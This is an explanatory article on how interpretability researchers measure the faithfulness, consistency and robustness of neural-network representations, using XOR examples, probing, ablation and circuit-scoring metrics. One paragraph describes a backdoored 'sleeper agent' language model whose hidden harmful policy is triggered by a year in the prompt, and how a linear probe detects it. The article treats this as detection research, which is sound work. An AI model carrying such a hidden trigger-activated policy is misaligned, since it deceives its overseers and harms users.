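# Measuring the faithfulness, consistency and robustness of learned internal representations

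## What is being measured

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers look inside the network, propose a description of what some part of it does, and then need a way to tell whether the description is right. They have devised many numerical scores for this, but the scores measure different things, so a description that does well on one can do badly on another.

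### The parts of a network

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a neural network as layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input, and the layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers. The list of activations that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. The last layer produces raw scores called logits, which a final step turns into probabilities or a decision.

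Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error on example data, usually from random starting values. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so researchers can reproduce a run by reusing its seed or make a fresh attempt by changing it.

A network for exclusive or (XOR) is small enough to check by hand. XOR takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute it, but two hidden units are enough. The weights below come from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

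h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

The network answers 1 if the output is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h1 counts how many inputs are 1. The unit h2 is active only when both are, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. The count and the "both" signal are features, which are properties of the input that the network encodes. This network encodes each feature in a single unit, but larger networks more often encode them as directions in the space of activations. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, point out that if any function of the input can be a feature, the definition includes everything, and that "human-interpretable"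 is also hard to define. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections proposed as the part that performs a task. The circuit for XOR in this network includes both hidden units.

Two tools recur in nearly every metric. A probe is a small separate model, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations. An ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to remove the information it carries. Setting h2 to zero in the XOR network leaves an output equal to h1, so the four answers become 0, 1, 1, 1 and the network computes inclusive or (OR).

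### Three questions about a description

Suppose someone says that h2 detects when both inputs are 1, and that the output subtracts it. This description is faithful if it is true of this network, consistent if the same mechanism appears in other networks trained for the same task, and robust if it still holds when the inputs or the details of the measurement change. A description can have some of these properties without the others.

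The table confirms that the description of h2 is faithful, but another network that computes XOR need not have a unit that fits it. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting points and obtained six distinct solutions in two families. The pattern of similarities among the hidden representations in one family was nearly uncorrelated with the pattern in the other. A simple hand-written alternative, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), also gives 0, 1, 1, 0, but neither of its units detects that both inputs are 1.

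An explanation can also be perfectly consistent but worthless. Saliency maps are heat maps that are meant to show which parts of an input drove a decision. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that some saliency methods produce the same output after the experimenter randomises the model's weights. Such a method would give the same result across any number of training runs, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that it explains nothing about the model.

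Robustness matters because a description's score can change with the test data, even when the network and the description stay the same. For example, the false description "this network computes OR" matches the network 100% of the time on data that happen to lack the input (1, 1), 75% of the time when all four inputs are equally common, and 50% of the time when (1, 1) makes up half of the data.

Terminology varies across the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes five dimensions of evaluation: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Its "stability" covers agreement both across seeds and across paraphrases of the input. The OR example is a reason to keep these separate. Any network that has learned XOR agrees with OR on the first three inputs, so retraining with new seeds would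 give a score of 100% every time as long as (1, 1) stayed out of the test.

### Faithful and merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

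Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

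The same paper introduced the graded notion of faithfulness. Critics had been using counterexamples to show that one method after another was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means that a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They called instead for degrees of faithfulness, which might vary across models, tasks and regions of the input space. The OR description, for example, is faithful on three inputs and unfaithful on the fourth. Their argument is best read as an expectation about large models, since a simple description can match a tiny network exactly, as "answer 1 when exactly one input is 1" does on all four inputs. They left it to others to formalise the graded criteria exactly, and much of the later work on metrics is an attempt to do so.

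They also identified an assumption behind many existing tests, without endorsing it: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for models with the same decisions must be unfaithful. The two hand-written XOR networks are a counterexample, because they give the same four answers by different means and a correct method should describe them differently. Theiss and colleagues show that the same problem arises when two networks agree on every possible input, not just four. If the networks have more units than the task requires, they can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated representations.

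### Information that is present and information that the network uses

Adding a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight of 0 to the XOR network lets a probe recover x1 exactly from the hidden layer, but doesn't change the network's output. Without h3, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no probe on the hidden layer can tell them apart, and a probe for x1 gets at most three of the four inputs right. With h3, it can get all four right.

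Trained networks can encode properties that their task does not require. In controlled synthetic tests, Ravichander and colleagues extracted such properties from representations with high accuracy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020).

A better probe would not solve the problem, because a probe learns from activations and labels, and neither depends on what the later layers do. Changing the outgoing weight of h3 from 0 to 5 flips the network's answer to (1, 1) from 0 to 1 but leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged. To distinguish the two networks, researchers have to change h3 itself, hold everything else fixed and check whether the output changes. With only three hidden units, they can instead work out the result from the weight. In a large model, an activation's effect passes through many layers of nonlinear units, so they have to run the experiment.

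Elazar and colleagues did so for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Their method first trains a linear probe for a property, such as a word's part of speech. The probe's weights define a direction w in activation space, and the method removes that direction from the representation h:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Amnesic probing then trains a new probe on what remains, removes the direction that probe uses too, and repeats. The researchers run the rest of the model on the altered representation and measure how much its performance drops. In the extended XOR network, a probe that reads x1 from h3 alone has w = (0, 0, 1), so removing that direction sets h3 to zero, leaves h1 and h2 untouched, and changes no answers. Across the properties Elazar and colleagues tested in real models, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

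Interventions can also give misleading results. Removing a direction can damage other information that shares it, so a drop in performance may have little to do with the property under study. A removal can also leave the answer unchanged even though the network was using what was removed. For example, if the original XOR network is given a second copy of h2, also with an outgoing weight of −2, the output for the input (1, 1) becomes −2 and the answer is still 0. Removing either copy changes the output to 0, which again gives the answer 0, while removing both makes the network compute OR. Each copy affects the output, but the network needs only one of them. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not show that the information was unused, so it is safer to conclude only that the network did not need it.

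Sometimes it only matters whether a representation contains certain information. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, activates a hidden harmful policy. A simple linear detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. Such a detector can be useful as an alarm whether or not the model relies on the direction that the detector uses.

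### Control baselines

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time returned brain regions that significantly predicted the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looks for signs of positive or negative sentiment in the activations. Some correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe achieved more than trivial accuracy.

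A control baseline is a deliberately meaningless case, which a sound metric should score low. The salmon and the BERT correlations are easy false positives to rule out, because a standard statistical correction for running many tests removes them. False positives are harder to rule out when a result is well above chance but no higher than the same analysis gives on a randomised network.

A linear probe can score far above chance on a layer that has learned nothing, as XOR shows. A hidden layer of a hundred ReLU units with random weights and biases maps the four possible input pairs to four points in a hundred-dimensional space, where a flat boundary can almost always split them into any two groups. A linear probe on this untrained layer will therefore almost always compute XOR with 100% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

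Different baselines rule out different mistakes. An untrained network shows how much of a result does not depend on training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) use control tasks to check whether the probe did the learning itself. They assign each word a random label, the same at every occurrence, and subtract the probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real property. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points. For ablations, the natural baseline is a random removal of the same size. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the version used in amnesic probing, which deletes as many directions as the real intervention but picks them at random. If the random deletion does as much harm as the real one, the harm is not specific to the property.

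*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correction against a randomised network a low bar. Many published results lack even this correction, and Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems. A description can beat every baseline while other descriptions fit the network equally well.

### Why researchers study small networks

That last problem is almost impossible to examine in a large model. One way to look for a circuit is to go through every subset of units, keeping only that subset each time and checking what the network computes. The XOR network has two hidden units, so there are four subsets. Keeping both units gives XOR, keeping only h1 gives OR, and keeping only h2 or neither unit always outputs 0. A single layer of 1,000 units has about 10^301 subsets, so researchers must use search methods that may miss good candidates.

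Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that even for XOR, many incompatible explanations scored perfectly. With small networks, researchers can also test every input, as in the table above, and build in a known mechanism to check a metric against.

Networks simple enough to be fully understood are less realistic. Goodfellow and colleagues set the weights of their XOR network by hand and warned that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would seldom find such clean whole numbers. Golechha and Dao object more broadly that most of the behaviours researchers had explained in this detail were simple enough not to need deep learning, and that the methods may not extend to complex ones such as dishonesty. A wrong result on a network with two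 hidden units shows that a metric is faulty, but a correct result is much weaker evidence about how the metric will behave on a language model.

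## Scoring whether known factors can be read from a representation

Researchers often know in advance which properties of the input they are looking for, so they can score a representation by how well a simple model recovers those properties from it. These scores measure what information is present but do not test whether the network uses it, as the idle unit h3 in the XOR network showed.

### Training and scoring a probe

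*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) follows a typical recipe. The researchers feed labelled sentences to a language model whose weights stay fixed. For each sentence they record the activations h at the last token, which is usually a punctuation mark (tokens are the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that a language model processes). The label y is 1 or 0, for instance 1 for a grammatical sentence. The probe turns the activations into a probability p that the label is 1:

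p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the following quantity over N sentences:

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The first part of the loss is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training sentences. The researchers choose the strength of the penalty, α, based on performance on a separate development set. It is good practice to report the final score on a third set not used for training or tuning.

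The usual score is accuracy, the share of labels that the probe gets right. Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### What the probe learns for itself

A probe learns from labels, so it can score well by learning the task itself. For example, many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise individual words can memorise a tag for each.

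Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task assigned these tags to words at random, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag. The score is

selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
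|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one, so its slight advantage on the real task may well come from memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, a one-hidden-layer probe scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with random ones.

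Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe reads parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity is 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. On an untrained version of the network, accuracy is 96.3%, almost as high as the second layer's, but selectivity is only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and the untrained network than from the second layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

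Control accuracy depends on how clearly the representation encodes word identity, as well as on the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by replacing a trained model with a random one, which substantially lowered control accuracy for all three probing methods it compared. A low selectivity can therefore come from a representation that identifies words well, even if it also encodes parts of speech. Selectivity is most informative when researchers compare different probes on the same representation.

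### How researchers check probes now

Control tasks are still a standard check, and Barez and colleagues teach the same subtraction in their 2026 survey. Recent studies adapt the random labels to test for shortcuts in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

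*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the idea to small models trained on tasks such as parity, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Its control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On parity, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy on the real labels was at least 99.97%. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which probes language models for information about political parties, adds untrained random directions as a second control. The real probes beat both the random directions and the probes trained on shuffled labels.

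Comparing a probe's performance on real and random labels cannot show whether it relies on a real but superficial clue. A probe for harmful requests might respond only to alarming words and still do much better on real labels than on shuffled ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes such a comparison for harmful requests, using a words-only baseline. The probes clearly beat this baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

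New data are often the more demanding test. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists held-out words, paraphrases and adversarial pairs as standard checks for a probe of moral content, but relies mainly on testing the probe on sentence constructions missing from its training data, where it scored 0.85. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), however, reports that probes for a writer's language proficiency did not generalize from one collection of learners' essays to another.

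*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with a randomised network into a formal hypothesis test, which eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes in standard probing analyses.

### Three scores for known factors

When researchers generate the data themselves, for example by drawing scenes with objects at chosen positions, they know every factor behind each input. They can then test whether the representation contains the factors and whether it keeps them separate. In this work, the numbers that make up a representation are called codes, and the function that produces them is called the encoder.

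**R²** measures how much of a factor's variation a probe can predict. The researcher fits a linear probe from all the codes to a factor z and compares its predictions ẑ with the true values on held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here z̄ is the factor's mean. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The overall score is the average over factors.

**The mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** pairs each factor with a different code. It uses the pairing π that makes the average absolute correlation as high as possible:

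MCC = (1/d) max over π of Σ |corr(z_i, c_π(i))|

where d is the number of factors and c_π(i) is the code paired with factor z_i. The correlation can be Pearson's, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, or Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the values. Researchers also use MCC to match the features that sparse autoencoders learn in different training runs.

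**DCI disentanglement** measures whether each code is concerned with only one factor. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, set out the calculation. A probe predicts every factor from the codes, and R_ij records how important code i is for predicting factor j. Dividing each code's importances by their total gives shares P_ij, and the code's score is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_d P_ij

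A code that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a code that matters equally for all d factors scores 0. The overall score averages these code scores, giving more weight to codes with more total importance. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness (whether each factor depends on only one code) and informativeness (how accurately the probe predicts the factors). Many papers report only disentanglement.

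The three scores can differ widely for the same representation. Suppose two independent factors, each with variance 1, produce the codes c1 = z1 + z2 and c2 = z1 − z2. A linear probe recovers both factors exactly, since z1 = (c1 + c2)/2 and z2 = (c1 − c2)/2, so R² is 1. Each code has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, so MCC is 0.71. Each code is equally important for predicting either factor, so disentanglement is 0.

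The scores disagree because they treat different changes to the codes as harmless.

| Change to codes that match the factors one to one | R², linear probe | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder, rescale or change sign | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Bend each code separately by a smooth, invertible function | Lowers the score | Harmless with Spearman, lowers the score with Pearson | Harmless with a suitable non-linear probe |
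| Mix the codes by an invertible linear map | Harmless | Usually lowers the score | Lowers the score |

R² suits the claim that a linear probe can recover a factor from the representation, but claiming that one particular code stands for one particular factor requires MCC or DCI. Eastwood and colleagues added a further score, explicitness, which measures how complex a probe must be to extract the factors. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies this extended set of scores to interpretability methods, using concepts known in advance.

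### Tests on hand-built encoders

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the metrics themselves. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on recovering hidden factors, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. They wrote the transformation from factors to codes by hand instead of training an encoder, so they knew what score a sound metric should give and could attribute any error to the metric. They usually used 1,000 samples and five factors, and averaged results over five seeds. Their four tests varied the correlation between factors, the number of factors left out of the codes, the number of surplus codes, and the amount of data available for scoring pure noise.

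Correlation between factors inflates MCC. Take the codes c1 = z1 + 0.5·z2 and c2 = 0.5·z1 + z2, where the factors have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ. Following Joshi and colleagues' derivation, the correlation between each factor and its matching code is

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9, although the encoder mixes them in exactly the same way. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed the factors. DCI was too low instead, falling almost to 0 for even moderate mixing, which makes a mixed encoder hard to distinguish from a useless one. R² was unaffected because a linear probe can undo the mixing whatever the correlation.

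R² is misleading when researchers use it to check what a single code contains. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to isolate one of three causally related factors. Its output predicted that factor with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two with 0.75 and 0.80 because the factors were related. When they deliberately mixed the other two factors into the output, R² for those factors fell to 0.54 and 0.66, even though the output now contained them. Their own score, T-MEX, tests whether a code still depends on a factor once the other factors are known, and counts departures from the expected pattern. It averaged 0.12 for the clean output and 2.00 for the corrupted one. T-MEX is not a general solution, however, as Joshi and colleagues judged that it fully passes none of their four tests.

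MCC does not detect dropped factors. If an encoder keeps one of ten independent factors and discards nine, MCC is still 1, because it covers only the matched pair. R² correctly falls to about 0.1. For DCI, Joshi and colleagues' results conflict. In their summary and a mathematical proof, disentanglement stays perfect when nine of ten factors are lost, but in their plotted experiment it declines as factors disappear. The scaling of the importances could explain the conflict. In the proof, lost factors have almost no importance and drop out of the average. Eastwood and colleagues instead scale the importances to add up to 1 for every factor. A single remaining code then has an importance of 1 for all ten factors, and disentanglement is 0. Informativeness would reveal the loss under either convention, which is a good reason to report it too.

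R² also fails part of this test. Some factors are redundant. For example, the voltage across a resistor equals current times resistance, so an encoder that keeps current and resistance loses no information by dropping voltage. None of the metrics accounted for redundancy involving several factors at once, and R² fell even though the encoder had lost no information.

Having more codes than factors causes further errors. Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor z as sin z and cos z, which together determine it. MCC was about 0.85, because it can match each factor to only one of the two codes, and it fell to about 0.65 when they spread each factor over ten codes. Extra codes inflated the disentanglement score instead. For an encoder that mixed all the factors linearly, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to 0.80 with ten, although the factors were no better separated.

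In their summary, Joshi and colleagues report that R² withstood three of the four tests: correlated factors, surplus codes and noise. But their detailed table marks it as failing on surplus codes, because it collapsed for one non-linear encoder.

The noise test is also easy for R² to pass, because the codes in that test are unrelated to the input. An untrained network is a harder test, because it scrambles the input but keeps some of it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated networks that received two factors in scrambled form. An untrained network with about 100 hidden units already gave an R² close to 1. They therefore recommend also predicting the activations from the factors, to measure how much of the representation's variance the factors explain. With 1,024 units, this reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained to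 output the factors, with a penalty on large weights, and about 0.2 for an untrained one.

They then tested DINOv3, a vision model, on drawn scenes with people and animals at known positions. A linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy. Tuning the probe's penalty raised the untrained copy's score to 0.66, so the baseline depended heavily on a routine choice. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Training added structure related to position, but most of the representation's variance was not linearly related to the positions.

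### The score that noise can reach

MCC can be well above 0 when the codes are pure noise. Across n samples, the measured correlation between a factor and an unrelated code varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 samples. MCC then searches m codes for the best match. The largest of m such correlations is typically about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from 0, which gives

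chance level of MCC ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

With 100 samples, the chance level for 16 codes is about 0.24, because √(2 ln 16) is 2.35. For 4,096 codes, the width of a layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, √(2 ln 4,096) is 4.08 and the chance level is about 0.41.

| Codes (m) | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

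The formula assumes far more codes than factors, so that matching one factor still leaves many codes for the others. It is only a rough guide in small samples. With half as many codes as samples, Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 on pure noise, while the formula gave 0.48.

They advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one code for every ten samples, but this ratio alone does not determine the chance level. The chance level is 0.21 with ten codes and 100 samples, but 0.04 with 1,000 codes and 10,000 samples, even though the ratio is the same. The number of samples matters much more than the number of codes. Going from 16 codes to 4,096 multiplies the chance level by only 1.7, while cutting the samples from 10,000 to 100 multiplies it by ten.

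An MCC of 0.45 from 100 labelled examples is therefore almost no evidence that a 4,096-code layer has recovered anything. Small evaluation sets can also distort comparisons between models. On 100 examples, the 4,096-code representation would score 0.17 higher than the 16-code one even if both were noise. Bringing the chance level down to 0.1 takes about 550 samples for 16 codes and 1,660 for 4,096 codes.

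R² largely avoids this problem because researchers fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on another. For MCC, they usually choose the pairs and measure their correlations on the same samples. Choosing the pairs on one half of the data and measuring them on the other would remove most of the advantage from the search. As a simpler safeguard, Joshi and colleagues recommend running every metric on random codes, with the numbers of codes, samples and factors unchanged, and publishing that score next to the real one.

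## Scoring a circuit by removing everything else

A proposed circuit, unlike a probe's score, is a claim about what the network uses. Researchers test it by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still produces the network's output. The result depends heavily on how they disable the rest.

### The procedure

Most of this work studies transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process it at each token separately. The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how this model predicts the next word after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is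 "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

Scoring a circuit takes four steps:

1. Choose the components or connections that belong to the circuit.
2. Run the network on a prompt, but replace every signal outside the circuit with a value that lacks the information needed for the task.
3. Let the circuit's own components compute as usual from whatever they now receive.
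4. Compare the output with the intact network's output, and average over many prompts.

Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name appears twice but keeps the information that a name should come next. They compared outputs by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 for the intact model and 3.10 for the circuit, or 87% of the model's score.

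### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left intact. Let M be the whole model, and let C∖K be the circuit without a subset K of its components.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, so the circuit and the model still match after both lose the same components.
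- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the others for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every component matters in at least one situation.

The XOR network with two copies of h2 shows that a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A circuit of h1 and one copy of h2 gives the right answers. Removing that copy from both the circuit and the network leaves the circuit computing OR, while the network still computes XOR using the other copy. Adding the second copy makes the circuit complete. Both copies pass the minimality test, because removing either one changes the output once the other is gone. The idle unit h3 would fail that test.

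GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but removing random subsets showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The full circuit passed that test, but a step-by-step search for the most damaging subsets found a completeness gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference.

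Backups also distort rankings of components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much replacing each group of heads lowers the logit difference. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When the researchers also held samples of the later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

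*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" in another sense, for the performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a similar measure "kill" and reverse the scale, so that 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as replacing all the candidate components. Wang and colleagues' definition requires checking every subset, which neither measure does.

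### Turning the comparison into a number

The usual score for tasks with one right and one wrong answer is the logit difference recovered:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

At a score of 100%, the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Above 100%, it favours the right answer more strongly than the model, and a negative score means the circuit favours the wrong answer.

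Researchers can average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the ratio of means is 89%. The separate ratios are 75% and 200%, so the mean of ratios is 137.5%. The circuit appears to fall slightly short of the full model by the first measure and to overshoot it by the second. A prompt on which the full model barely prefers the right answer can dominate the mean of ratios, because the denominator of its ratio is close to 0.

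Recent papers also subtract a baseline, F(∅), which is the score with every component ablated:

normalised faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

If ablating everything in the example still left an average logit difference of 1, the circuit's score would fall from 89% to (2 − 1) / (2.25 − 1) = 80%.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full probability distributions instead of two logits:

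KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to output y. KL is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge in either direction. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, a circuit that gives 50% to each has a KL of 0.19 and recovers 0% of the logit difference. A circuit that gives them 95% and 5% has a KL of 0.14 but recovers 212%. The two circuits are about equally far from the model by KL, but judged by logit difference, the first would seem useless and the second better than the model.

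The same problem affects scores that summarise faithfulness across circuits of many sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two common ones. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it rewards overshooting. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises overshooting as much as falling short.

### Six choices that define an ablation

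Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break the procedure into six choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six the same way.

| Choice | Main options | Used for the 87% score |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features | Attention heads |
| Component | Nodes (a part's whole output), edges (a connection between two parts), or branches (a whole path from input to output) | Nodes |
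| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another input, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit leaves out | Only those left out |
| Direction | Start from a normal prompt and destroy signals, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore them | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Some ablation choices follow from the claim being tested. For example, Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges to test a circuit made of edges. The replacement value is harder to choose. Zero is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. Replacing an activation with its mean over the reference prompts keeps what is constant across them and removes what varies. Resampling uses the activation from another prompt, called the donor,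 so each replacement is a value the network produces. Another option is to search for the constant that harms the network's performance least.

The XOR network shows how much the replacement value can matter. If the proposed circuit is h1 alone, h2 has to be replaced. The full network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0.

- **Zero:** the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. Three are exact and one is wrong by 2, so the mean squared error is 1.
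- **Mean:** h2 averages 0.25, so the outputs become −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. None is exact, but the mean squared error is only 0.75.
- **Resampling:** h2 takes its value from one of the four inputs at random. The mean squared error is 1.5.

The choice can also change which circuit looks better. The next table compares the circuit h1 with the equally small circuit h2.

| Replacement | Error when keeping only h1 | Error when keeping only h2 |
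|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Resampling | 1.5 | 1 |

Zero ablation favours h1, while the other two favour h2. Neither circuit computes XOR, so the scores are ranking two incomplete descriptions.

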